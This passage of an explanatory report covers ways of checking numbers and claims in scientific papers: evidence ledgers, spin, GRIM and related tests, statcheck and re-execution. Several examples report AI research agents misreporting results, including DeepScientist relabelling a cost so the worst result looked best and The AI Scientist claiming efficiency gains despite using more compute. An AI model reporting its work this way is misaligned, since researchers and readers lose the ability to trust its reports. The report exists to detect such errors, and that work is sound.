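| "87.2% accuracy" | R17's accuracy entry, the conversion to a percentage, and the number of decimals |
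| "4.0 percentage points better" | the accuracy entries of R17 and R12, and the subtraction |
| "86.0 ± 0.9% over five runs" | all five accuracy entries, and the formulas for the average and the spread |
| a curve in a figure | the plotted data, the runs they came from, and the plotting script |

Rounding is simple if it happens once, at the end. An accuracy of 87.249% rounds to 87.2%, but if somebody first rounds it to 87.25% for a table and later rounds the table's value, the paper may say 87.3%. Programs also round exact halves differently. Python's built-in function rounds 87.25 to 87.2, and Excel's rounds it to 87.3. A checker needs the rounding rule, or it may report a difference in convention as an error.

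The units of a difference can also be ambiguous. The new classifier's 87.2% is 4.0 percentage points above the older method's 83.2%, or 4.8% higher in relative terms. Both differences are correct, but neither appears in a log, so a checker can't find "4.8" by searching and needs the formula to recompute it.

An average depends on which runs it includes. If the five runs got 218, 215, 212, 216 and 214 items right, the average accuracy is 86.0%, but without the third run it would be 86.3%. The reason for leaving out a run matters, so the binding should also list excluded runs and their status.

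The number after "±" is even more ambiguous. For these runs, it could be 0.9 (the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs), 0.8 (the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of runs), or 0.4 (the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average). A reader who doesn't know which formula produced a reported ±0.4 can't tell whether it is right.

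For each figure, the author should save the plotted values in a file, link those values to their runs, and record the hashes of the file, the plotting script and the image. A hash of the image alone shows that the picture hasn't changed, but not that its curves came from R17. With the values and the script, a checker can redraw the figure. The script should include any smoothing, since a smoothed training curve can hide a collapse halfway through. If Schön's journals had required this, each of his curves would have needed its own data file, and the files for two devices with identical noise would have contained identical measurements.

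Current systems do less to trace figures than text. Data-to-paper, as Ifargan and colleagues described it in 2024, produced only text and tables. ScientistOne's papers include figures, but its claim provenance rate is based on sentences that contain numbers.

### When a newer run replaces the old one

A correct binding can go out of date. Suppose somebody fixes five wrong labels in the test set and evaluates the classifier again as run R22. R17 is still in the log, its accuracy is still 0.872, and the link from the abstract still works, so a checker that only compares the number with its source will find nothing wrong.

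Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, built a ledger for this problem. When R22 replaces R17, the ledger marks the claims that relied on R17 as stale, unless they have other sufficient support. It doesn't allow the manuscript out until somebody updates the affected statements. (Their system is unrelated to AutoResearchClaw, the agent with the registry of values.)

The ledger has to represent how the evidence for a claim fits together. "Our classifier beats the older method" needs both R17 and R12, so losing either run undermines it. If a second comparison on another dataset would be enough by itself, the claim can survive the loss of the first. The ledger stores each sufficient combination as a support set. A claim *c* remains live under this rule:

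live(*c*) ⇔ every item in at least one support set is live, and every required premise and other declared dependency is live

Here the support sets could be {R17, R12} and {R30, R31}, where R30 and R31 are the two runs on the other dataset. If R22 replaces R17, the claim stays live because the second set still supports it. A required premise could be the justification for assuming that the test items are independent. Losing it would make the claim stale regardless of the runs' results.

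Kumar and colleagues tested the ledger on 13 real corrections from the history of nine scientific software projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In all 13 cases, the ledger flagged the manuscript's reference to the outdated result and cleared the flag once the reference named the new one. But the team wrote the links between evidence and claims themselves and used a simple stand-in for a research agent. The test therefore shows that the ledger follows the links it has, but not whether agents would record the right ones.

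Simulations by the same team suggest that even a few missing links make the ledger less reliable. When the team deleted 5% of the links at random, 17.2% of the statements that the ledger should have blocked got through. Deleting 10% raised this to 24.2%. It reached 57.1% when they recorded every joint requirement as a set of alternatives, as if R17 or R12 alone could show that the new classifier was better. Extra links also caused errors, because a false source of support can keep a claim live after its real evidence is gone. The percentages depend on the artificial claims used in the simulations.

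Missing links were common in the manuscript that Zhou and Yu studied. A program with fixed rules picked out 398 sentences that looked like claims, and only 151 of them had an entry in the project's index. All 167 claims in the index had at least one piece of evidence attached, but an adjudicator who examined 30 of them found the evidence sufficient for 10.

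## Do the sentences say what the numbers say?

A number can match its log entry while the sentence around it is false. In their study of ScientistOne and four other research agents, Meng and colleagues mention a paper with the phrase "sub-millisecond latency" in its text, although its results table gave 7.9 milliseconds. A program that compares the paper's digits with the log would miss the error, because the phrase contains no digits.

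Another agent in the study, DeepScientist, was asked to reduce the cost of sending data through cloud networks. In its paper, it renamed the cost "utility" and stated that higher was better, so the older method's cost of 1035.1 looked like the best result when it was the worst. (An appendix instead says that a result worse than the older method's looked like an improvement.) The audit flagged the paper because its main score also differed by 26.7% from the value the code produced when the auditors ran it. If the agent had copied the cost correctly and only reversed its meaning, comparing the values would not have revealed the error.

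An agent can also replace the measure that matters with a more flattering one. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes a case involving The AI Scientist, an early research agent from Sakana AI. The agent was supposed to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the agent still reported "improved training efficiency."

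Other errors are harder to see. In the earlier example, run R17 of the new classifier got 218 of 250 test items right, and run R12 of the older method got 208. "Significantly better" is a statistical claim, though it can read as a plain description of that gap, and the two accuracies aren't enough to check it. Suppose the classifiers disagreed on 20 items, and the new one was right on 15 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, which most researchers would call significant. If they disagreed on 40 items and the new one was right on 25, the probability would be about 15%. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a checker needs both runs' predictions for each item.

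A claim that uses words such as "because" or "thanks to" needs its own evidence. To show that the new classifier's third layer raises accuracy, the researchers need a run that leaves out only that layer. R12 doesn't show this, because it tested a different method. A claim can also be broader than the test. If all 250 items were product reviews in English, the result doesn't support a claim about reviews in other languages.

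### Spin in clinical trials

Medical researchers call this kind of writing "spin" and have measured how common it is. Clinical trials suit this research because they usually have a named primary outcome, the main result the trial is meant to measure, which a reader can compare with the conclusion.

Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 616 reports of trials published in December 2006 and selected the 72 with a clear primary outcome that showed no statistically significant benefit. Two readers then looked for wording that presented the treatment as beneficial or drew attention away from the result, whatever the writers' motive.

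They found spin in the results section of 37.5% of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 58.3%. In the main text, spin appeared in 29.2% of the results sections, 43.1% of the discussions and 50.0% of the conclusions. Spin was more common where authors interpreted the numbers than where they reported them. It was most common in the abstract's conclusions, so readers who look only there see the part most likely to mislead them.

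A paper can report every number correctly and still use spin, describing its results more favorably than the numbers justify. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found overly optimistic language in the reports of 20 of 71 trials, often describing a nonsignificant result as "encouraging" or a "trend toward improvement." Five trial reports included unsupported claims that treatments were equivalent. A nonsignificant difference doesn't establish equivalence, because the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference.

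Authors also choose the wrong comparison. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* looked at 51 abstracts with nonsignificant primary outcomes and found that 11 emphasized a significant change within one group. Treated children may improve a great deal, but if untreated children improve just as much, the treatment has shown no benefit.

### Checking a sentence piece by piece

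A reader or program checking a sentence first has to split it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. Suppose R17 also logged a time of 7.9 milliseconds per item, and an agent writes, "Thanks to its third layer, our robust classifier beats the older method by 4.0 percentage points with sub-millisecond latency."

| Step | In the example | Who can do it |
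|---|---|---|
| Split the sentence | four claims: the 4.0-point gain, the latency, the third layer as the cause, and robustness | a language model |
| Classify each claim | two are numerical, one is causal, and one has no defined meaning yet | a language model |
| Fetch the bound evidence | R17's and R12's accuracies and R17's latency; no run without the third layer | an ordinary program |
| Recompute | 87.2 − 83.2 = 4.0, which is correct; 7.9 < 1 is false | an ordinary program |
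| Judge the wording | nothing supports "thanks to" or "robust" | a language model, with a person for difficult cases |
| Rewrite or remove | correct the latency and delete the two unsupported claims | a language model or the author |

The corrected sentence might read, "On 250 test items, our classifier scored 4.0 percentage points higher than the older method and took 7.9 milliseconds per item." It should then go through the check again, since rewriting can introduce errors.

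The deterministic steps in the middle depend on the language model's earlier work. A program can compare 7.9 with 1 only after the model has translated "sub-millisecond" into "less than 1 millisecond." If the model drops "thanks to" while splitting the sentence, no later step will check for the missing run. Saving the atomic claims next to the original sentence helps because a person can then quickly compare the two.

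The checker also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. *SciLens* (2026) describes a system that checks claims against tables and figures, with a strict rule for tables. The system accepts a claim only if the table supports all its central parts, and refutes it if any of them is contradicted, missing or unclear. Background details count against the claim only if the table directly contradicts them. This rule works for deciding whether to accept a claim, but an author needs to know which problem the checker found. She can immediately correct a latency figure that the table contradicts, but a missing comparison may require another experiment.

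A model can also judge a claim correctly from the wrong evidence, for example by reading the wrong row of a table. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) therefore tests whether models pick out the cells needed to verify a claim, as well as whether they judge it correctly.

### Scoring a whole report

*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes four measures of how well a report's evidence withstands scrutiny. They use a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and those steps to claims. The paper focuses mainly on literature reviews, but a log entry could also serve as a source.

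Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to their sources:

PCov = claims with a complete path / all claims

Provenance soundness measures whether the cited sources support the claims. Each pair of a claim *c* and a source *s* that it cites gets a score *v*(*c*, *s*) from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source supports the claim. The pair counts as valid if its score is above a threshold τ, which depends on the field:

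PSnd = pairs with *v*(*c*, *s*) > τ / all pairs

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report reveals:

CTran = conflicts reported / conflicts that exist

Audit effort is the average time *T* that an expert needs to verify a claim, measured on a sample of *n* claims:

AEff = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ) / *n*

If an agent ties "sub-millisecond latency" to the log entry of 7.9 milliseconds, the claim counts toward coverage but lowers soundness. Both can be low in practice. For Zhou and Yu's manuscript, the index entries and the adjudicator's verdicts from the previous section correspond roughly to 38% coverage and 33% soundness.

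The definitions still need work. In the paper's example, a report with three claims and four sources has a soundness of 0.25. This is one valid pair out of four in the caption, which fits the formula, but one traceable claim out of four in the text, although the report has only three claims. In addition, the conflicts in the example are between a source and a claim, while the formula counts conflicts between two sources. Researchers would have to settle such details before using the scores to compare agents.

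Contradiction transparency is also hard to measure in practice, because somebody has to find all the conflicts, including those the report left out. The paper suggests estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, which is quicker than timing experts. But a claim with a single source can take a long time to judge if its wording is vague.

### How well models check claims against tables and figures

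Benchmarks for this task usually contain false claims made by editing true ones. The edits can leave clues, such as an added "not," that let a model spot a false claim without reading the evidence. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimEval*, edited the evidence instead. They took sentences from 180 published papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, and altered the evidence so that it no longer supported them, for example by changing a table cell or swapping two labels in a figure's legend.

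Their main measure is pair accuracy. A system gets credit for a claim only if it accepts the original evidence and rejects the altered version, so random guessing scores 25%. Fourteen teams entered a competition based on the dataset, which Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, describe. The table combines its results with an earlier one from the dataset paper:

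| System | Could it compare the two versions? | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The two best teams | yes | 98.1% |
| Best team that judged each version separately | no | 73.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (development set) | no | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (development set) | no | 70.2% |
| o4-mini (earlier version of the dataset) | no | 60.6% |

The 98.1% is a misleading measure of checking because a system that sees both versions can look for the difference between them, while someone reading a real paper has only one version. One of the two leading teams also had people review some of its answers.

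Systems that judge each version separately may not be far behind people. The best team without access to pairs scored 86.5 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to supported and refuted claims. Human annotators averaged 87.9 for tables and 89.6 for figures, but on a sample of only 80 examples from the earlier version of the dataset, so the comparison is approximate.

These scores also apply only to fairly clear claims. The test excluded sentences with terms such as "large margin" or "competitive," which the annotators labeled separately because they couldn't tell whether the evidence justified the words.

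Finding a claim that needs checking is much harder than judging one that has already been picked out. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, gave six language models 31 complete manuscripts and asked for ordinary reviews. In each manuscript, human peer reviewers had noticed a contradiction between the text and a figure or table. In one, the caption described part of the system as taking text input, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it.

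Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but the AI graders accepted only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. In a separate run, naming the figure without calling it flawed raised that share from 4.3% to 20.4%. Telling the models to look for inconsistencies didn't help. The true rates may be lower still, because the graders were lenient. When two of the researchers reread 19 accepted reviews, both agreed with the graders on only 10. The six models tested didn't include newer ones such as Claude Fable 5, which might do better.

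A binding identifies the figure or log entry a checker needs to examine, and that kind of help made the most difference here. But even with the figure named, the models missed about four in five contradictions.

### Words without a threshold

ScientistOne checks its drafts for exaggeration using fixed rules that count exaggerated words and a language model that looks for claims too strong for the evidence. Some exaggeration still gets through. On one task, three attempts by the agent produced papers that an AI reviewer rated 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences partly to phrases like "near-optimal" in the rejected papers, while the accepted ones made more careful claims from the same data.

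"Near-optimal" is hard to check because it doesn't specify how near, and often nobody knows the optimum. On the cloud-network task, ScientistOne found a solution with a cost of 618.08, compared with 626.24 for a human expert. Other versions of its search, some much larger, all ended between 618.07 and 618.09. These close results don't establish that the solution is near-optimal, because the searches may all have missed the same better solution. A proven lower bound, meaning a cost that no solution can beat, would show the largest possible gap between 618.08 and the optimum.

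"Robust" is incomplete in a similar way, because a classifier may cope well with spelling mistakes and badly with a new topic. Writers can make such words checkable by stating the threshold they stand for:

| Vague word | What is missing | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| near-optimal | the optimum or a bound, and the allowed gap | "costs at most 1% more than the proven lower bound" |
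| robust | the kind of change, and the acceptable loss | "loses less than 2 points of accuracy when 10% of the words are misspelled" |
| by a large margin | the size of the difference, and its uncertainty | "4.0 points higher (95% interval: 0.5 to 7.5)" |
| competitive | the rival methods, and the allowed gap | "within 1 point of each of the three methods in the results table" |

(The interval in the third row assumes that the two classifiers disagreed on 20 items.)

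It is best to choose the threshold before running the experiment. An author who already knows that misspellings lower her classifier's score by 6 points can define "robust" as losing less than 7, and a sentence calling the classifier robust will pass any check. Words such as "promising" and "elegant" have no natural threshold, so the author should present them as opinions or leave them out.

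## Can a reported number be shown impossible without any records?

A reader who has only the published paper can't follow a number back to a log, but can sometimes use arithmetic to show that the number is impossible. A sample of a given size can produce only certain averages, and some pairs of statistics can't come from the same data. Researchers in psychology and medicine built most of the tests that use these facts, often because authors wouldn't share their data.

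### Averages that no answers could produce

Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be a whole number too. To two decimals, a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the reported mean is impossible.

Nick Brown and James Heathers named this check the GRIM test, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means." If a paper reports a mean *M* to *D* decimal places from *N* answers, the total must satisfy

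*N*(*M* − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) ≤ total < *N*(*M* + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ)

and the mean fails if no whole number lies in that range. For 5.19, the range runs from 145.18 to 145.46. Brown and Heathers were able to test 71 psychology papers, and 36 of them had at least one impossible mean, according to Allard.

Accuracy is also a mean of whole numbers, because each test item counts as 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the 250 items of the running example, 218 correct answers give 87.2% and 219 give 87.6%, so a reported 87.3% is impossible.

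A failure means that the reported value, the sample size and the description of the scoring can't all be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The 87.3% could be the average of three runs that got 218, 218 and 219 items right. Or the researchers may have dropped five faulty items and scored 214 out of 245. In either case the experiment is real and the paper has left out a detail.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, describes a false alarm of this kind. A study of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal reported mean attractiveness ratings, and a critic judged several of them impossible. The researchers replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings, so the correct divisor was two or three times the number of people, which made some of those means possible. Ages cause similar trouble, since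 a researcher may record them in whole years or compute them from dates of birth.

The preprint also discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and a score that should have been a whole number. The trial's paper reported means of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest possible means are 227 / 40 = 5.675 and 231 / 40 = 5.775, which round up to 5.68 and 5.78, so both reported values fail. Both would be correct if somebody had cut off the third decimal instead of rounding. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values.

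GRIM gets weaker as the sample grows, because the possible values move closer together:

| Test items | Gap between possible accuracies | Share of one-decimal percentages that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 points | 5% |
| 250 | 0.4 points | 25% |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 50% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.1 points or less | 100% |

A randomly invented accuracy with one decimal place has about a one in four chance of passing GRIM on a 250-item test. In a table of ten such numbers, at least one would almost certainly fail. But many machine-learning test sets have 10,000 items or more, and at that size GRIM can't rule out any percentage with one decimal place.

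### Standard deviations and possible datasets

GRIMMER, which Jordan Anaya introduced in 2016, extends the idea to the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. For 28 answers with a total of 145, the sum of the squared answers is

*Q* = 27 × SD² + 145² / 28

*Q* must be a whole number. It must also be odd, because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, and the total here is odd.

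| Reported SD | Range for *Q* | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 788.81 to 789.45 | yes, *Q* = 789 |
| 1.20 | 789.45 to 790.10 | no, 790 is even |
| 1.21 | 790.10 to 790.75 | no, the range has no whole number |
| 1.22 | 790.75 to 791.41 | yes, *Q* = 791 |

GRIMMER starts from a possible total, so the R package scrutiny runs GRIM first. GRIM's assumptions also apply to GRIMMER, and a failure has two additional innocent explanations. The researchers may have used the other formula for the standard deviation, which divides by 28 instead of 27, or they may have mislabeled a standard error as a standard deviation.

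SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) searches for datasets that fit the published mean and standard deviation. It starts with any set of answers that has the right mean. Then it repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which keeps the mean fixed, until the standard deviation also matches. Running the search many times gives a collection of datasets that could have produced the published values.

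Sometimes very few sets of answers fit a reported mean and standard deviation. If 28 answers on a scale from 1 to 7 have a mean of 6.50 and a standard deviation of 1.50, they must be twenty-five 7s, two 3s and a 1, so a paper that described them as bell-shaped would be wrong. If the mean is 5.18 and the standard deviation is 1.22, many sets fit. One has thirteen 4s, two 5s, eight 6s and five 7s, and another has a 1, eight 4s, two 5s and seventeen 6s. SPRITE can't determine which of the possible sets is the real one.

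If a thorough SPRITE search finds no dataset that matches the reported statistics, the statistics or the stated scale must be wrong. Strange-looking datasets are weaker evidence, because real answers pile up at the top of a scale when nearly everyone likes something, and the paper may have misstated the scale's limits.

### Recomputing p-values

Statcheck checks *p*-values in psychology papers, which often report the numbers needed to recalculate them. A paper might say "*t*(28) = 2.00, *p* = .04." The *t* statistic compares an effect with its uncertainty, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The *t* statistic and degrees of freedom determine *p*, which should be .055 here, above the usual .05 limit for statistical significance. Statcheck calls an error that crosses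 this limit a gross inconsistency.

The program converts an article to plain text, finds results in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), and recomputes each *p*-value, allowing for rounding. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* used it on more than 250,000 *p*-values from eight major journals. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* gives the survey's exact rates:

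| | Any inconsistency | Gross inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| Share of all *p*-values checked | 9.7% | 1.4% |

These rates count inconsistencies, most of which have nothing to do with fraud. *Transparency, quality, and statistical consistency of meta-analytic systematic reviews* points out that the mistake may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom rather than the *p*-value. If the 2.00 in the example is a typo for 2.20, the *p*-value is correct. An author may also have used a one-sided test, which halves the *p*-value, or adjusted the *p*-value because the study included many tests.

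Statcheck also misses many results. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* compared its output with hand-coded articles and found that it extracted 648 of 1,120 results (57.9%). According to *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, statcheck can't read results that depart from APA style, so its estimates of how common errors are could be too low or too high.

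### Groups that are too alike

John Carlisle, a British anesthetist, developed a test for clinical trials that assign patients to treatments at random. The first table in a report of such a trial usually compares the groups before treatment on measures such as average age, weight and blood pressure. Any differences at that point should be due to chance.

For each row, Carlisle computes the *p*-value for the difference between the groups from the published means, standard deviations and group sizes. If the assignment was random, these *p*-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 0 mean the groups differ more than chance would explain. Too many near 1 mean the groups are suspiciously similar, which can happen when somebody makes up both columns with too little random variation. Ten independent rows would all have *p*-values above 0.5 only once in 1,024 trials.

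In 2012 Carlisle applied the method to 168 trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anesthesiologist, and found patterns that were very unlikely to occur by chance. Investigators later concluded that Fujii had fabricated data in well over 100 papers.

Unlike GRIM, this test can only show that a table is improbable, not impossible, and it assumes that the rows are independent. Weight and blood pressure tend to rise together, so one chance imbalance can show up in several rows. Some trials deliberately balance age or sex across the groups, which makes the groups more alike. Reporting a standard error in place of a standard deviation makes the groups look too different, and coarse rounding can make their means identical.

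A real trial can fail a screen because of an error in how participants were assigned to groups. In 2017 Carlisle screened more than 5,000 trials, and one of those he flagged was PREDIMED, a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet. Its investigators then discovered that some participants hadn't been randomized individually. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected analysis.

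### Digits

Other tests examine the digits. Many collections of numbers that span several powers of ten, such as town populations, follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). The first digit is then 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. Last digits should often be spread evenly from 0 to 9 if the measurements are recorded in steps much smaller than the range they cover. People who invent numbers tend to favor some digits and avoid others.

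Digit tests need a lot of numbers, and they give false alarms when their assumptions don't hold. In the running example, the accuracies are between 82% and 90%, so nearly all begin with 8. Every possible accuracy on 250 items is a multiple of 0.4%, so the last digit of a one-decimal percentage is always even. A table of genuine results would therefore fail tests of either the first or the last digit. Rounding by hand and instruments that read in steps of 5 have the same effect, so an unusual distribution of digits is at most a reason to ask for the raw data.

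### Scores that must fit together

Machine-learning papers usually report several scores for the same predictions, and this gives a stronger test than GRIM. Suppose that 100 of the 250 items belong to the positive class (say, spam) and 150 don't, and that R17's predictions were as follows:

| | Labeled positive | Labeled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 82 | 18 |
| Actually negative | 14 | 136 |

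In this confusion matrix, accuracy is (82 + 136) / 250 = 87.2%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of positive items that the classifier found, or 82 / 100 = 82.0%. Precision is the share of its positive labels that were right, or 82 / 96 = 85.4%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 83.7%.

Readers seldom see the confusion matrix, but they can work backward to it from the reported metrics. Suppose a test set has 250 items, 100 of them positive. A recall of 82.0% means 82 true positives. An accuracy of 87.2% means 218 correct answers, so the other 136 are true negatives. That leaves 14 false positives, which gives a precision of 85.4%. If the paper reports a precision of 88.0%, at least one of its numbers is wrong, even though 88.0% could be a valid precision for another classifier.

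*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a program that searches for counts of true positives and true negatives that would give every reported score after rounding. If no such counts exist, either the scores or the assumptions about the experiment must be wrong. Even without the program, a reader can reject an accuracy higher than both sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative items that the classifier labels correctly), because accuracy is a weighted average of the two.

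The paper's example shows how easily a typo can cause a failure. For a test set of 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, it gives an accuracy of 0.6801 and lists two pairs of counts as matching it: 743 true positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. Those pairs have accuracies of 0.6820 and 0.6821, so the example as printed would fail the test.

*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) is free software that runs these checks for 20 common scores. The checks are less powerful for cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts, test on each part in turn and average the results, because many combinations of results can give the same average. For averaged scores, the method covers only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the mean of the last two.

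Even so, it found a serious problem in research on predicting premature births from electrical signals of the uterus. The standard dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative recordings, and several papers reported nearly perfect predictions. Fazekas and Kovács took the scores of one paper and tried all 918 ways of dividing the recordings into five parts, but none could produce those scores. The scores became possible if the test data also included artificial positives generated from the real ones, which raised the number of positives from 38 to 244. An earlier team had to rebuild the methods of 11 papers to reach the same diagnosis.

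The two also tested the scores reported in 100 papers about finding blood vessels in images of the retina. Some researchers score every pixel, while others leave out the image's black border, which is easy to label correctly. About 30% of the reported scores fit neither choice. The rest fit only one, which means that many papers had ranked their methods against scores calculated the other way.

Scores can also fail a consistency check because the paper defines them in an unusual way. The scores in one highly cited paper on skin lesions seemed inconsistent until Fazekas and Kovács noticed that they were averages over both classes, weighted by class size. Papers on problems with more than two classes often average precision, recall and F1 over the classes, and the averaged F1 needn't follow the formula above.

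### Screening in trial reviews and with AI

Reviewers of medical evidence now have a formal procedure for such questions. *INSPECT-SR*, by Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, presents a tool for judging whether a randomized trial is trustworthy enough to include in a systematic review, which combines the results of many studies. Brown and Heathers are co-authors, and Carlisle helped write the 2024 protocol for the tool's development. The tool has 21 items in four domains, according to the documentation of bayesma, a software package that implements it. The items cover much more than arithmetic, including notices such as retractions.

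*INSPECT-SR* defines problematic trials as those with serious concerns about their data or findings, whether from misconduct or honest error, so reviewers don't have to decide whether anyone cheated. Either can distort a treatment guideline. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* reported in 2025 that the developers had submitted the tool for endorsement by Cochrane, the international network that produces many of these reviews.

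The Medical Evidence Project looks for such papers. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2025), the nonprofit behind Retraction Watch, launched it with a $900,000 grant to find flawed studies that affect human health. Gizmodo described a two-year effort with up to five investigators and a tip line. Heathers works on the project, and some of the problems he finds don't involve numbers. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that Heathers found the same few odd phrases, such as "Kolmogorovor information complexity," in about 200 papers about patients. Heathers suspects that a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts, produced them from one original.

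Statcheck is limited by how well it finds the numbers, and AI models can help with that step. In a thesis at Leiden University, Pleunes had a language model extract test results from articles, including results not in APA format. The extraction was 97–99% accurate, and in articles whose web version contained all the results, the program detected 98.4% of them. The thesis also includes a script that extracts the inputs for GRIM. At 98% accuracy, a survey of 10,000 results would still contain about 200 misreadings, so a person has to compare each flagged number with the paper before accusing anyone.

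*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a different kind of screening, for tables that an AI model made up. It uses a language model to look for a mismatch between a table's numbers and its text and structure. The paper reports a high detection rate with few false alarms, but the method does worse on tables from AI models that weren't used to develop it. The paper recommends using the score only to choose papers for manual review, and says a high score alone isn't evidence of misconduct.

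### Invented numbers that pass

None of the arithmetic tests can detect numbers computed correctly from fake data. If someone invents 250 predictions, saves them in a file and scores them with a script, the accuracy will be a multiple of 0.4%, the confusion matrix will add up and every *p*-value will match its test statistic. The insurance study's average mileages were correct averages of the rows in its spreadsheet, most or all of which were fake. GRIM software is also free, so a careful forger can run it before submitting a paper.

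Carlisle's later work suggests how much false data readers miss when they can't see individual patient data. In 2021 he reported on 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with individual patient data contained false data, compared with 2% of the 373 trials without. The editors had asked for data partly where they were already suspicious, so the two groups aren't directly comparable, but most of the gap is probably because false data are easier to detect in a spreadsheet than in a summary table.

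Impossibility tests work even less well on papers by AI agents. In the outputs of nine research agents, *Beyond fabrication* found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. If R16 and R17 used the same 250 items, R16's accuracy will pass GRIM even when it is reported in R17's row. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, classified 206 reported results in AI-written papers that didn't match what the code had produced. Only 2.9% were mathematically impossible, while 85.9% conflicted with logs or other files that the agent had saved.

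## What does running the experiment again add?

An invented accuracy of 87.2% can pass every arithmetic check, but it is harder to write a program that gets 218 of 250 answers right. If someone else runs the paper's code on its data and also gets 218, they know that the code can produce the reported number and that the files are complete enough to run.

### Re-execution and replication

Re-execution reuses the original code and data, while replication collects new data to find out whether the finding holds. There are also steps in between, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) separates them by how much of the original work the checker reuses. For the classifier in run R17, they would look like this:

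| What the checker does | In the example | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the authors' code on their data | trains with R17's seed and scores the same 250 items | the code and data produce the reported number |
| Writes new code from the paper's description | builds the three-layer network herself and uses the same data | the description is sufficient, and the result doesn't depend on a quirk in the authors' code |
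| Changes a reasonable choice in the analysis | cleans the text differently before training | the result doesn't depend on that choice |
| Collects new data | has people label 250 fresh items | the finding extends beyond the original data |

(Many authors call the first three rows reproducibility and the last replicability. The Association for Computing Machinery, ACM, used the two words the other way round until 2020, so older computer science papers can be confusing.)

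A paper can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, researchers repeated 100 published studies with new participants. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. We can infer very little from this difference about whether the original authors calculated their numbers correctly.

A checker can re-run an experiment from different points, and starting further back checks more but takes more work. If someone changed 209 correct answers to 218 in R17's metrics file, re-running only the table script would print 87.2% again, but re-running the evaluator on the saved predictions would give 209. If someone had edited the predictions too, the checker would have to run the trained classifier again, and if she doubted the classifier, she would have to retrain it.

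### Data editors, certificates and badges

Some journals employ people to do this. The American Economic Association appointed its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, in 2018. His team examines the code and data behind accepted papers before publication, runs the code where it can, and sends the authors a list of problems to fix. CODECHECK, which Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen started, is a lighter version that any journal can use. Volunteers follow the authors' instructions, compare the output with the paper's figures and tables, and publish a dated certificate describing what they managed to run. They don't judge whether the method was right. Eglen issued one of these certificates for the Imperial College simulation that influenced Britain's COVID-19 policy in March 2020.

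Computer science conferences award badges. The ACM has separate badges for putting the files in a public archive, for files that reviewers found to work, and for results that another team also obtained. Readers should check which badge a paper has, since the one for availability doesn't mean that anyone ran the code.

Large studies show how much difference such checking makes. In 2019 João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues, some of whom also built noWorkflow, re-ran notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen did the same in 2024 with notebooks accompanying biomedical papers. Ana Trisovic and colleagues ran R scripts from the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, in 2022. Miloš Fišar and colleagues organized hundreds of reviewers to check articles in the journal *Management Science*, which has required authors to submit code and data since 2019.

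| What they re-ran | Ran without errors | Gave the same results |
|---|---|---|
| 863,878 notebooks from GitHub | 24% | 4% |
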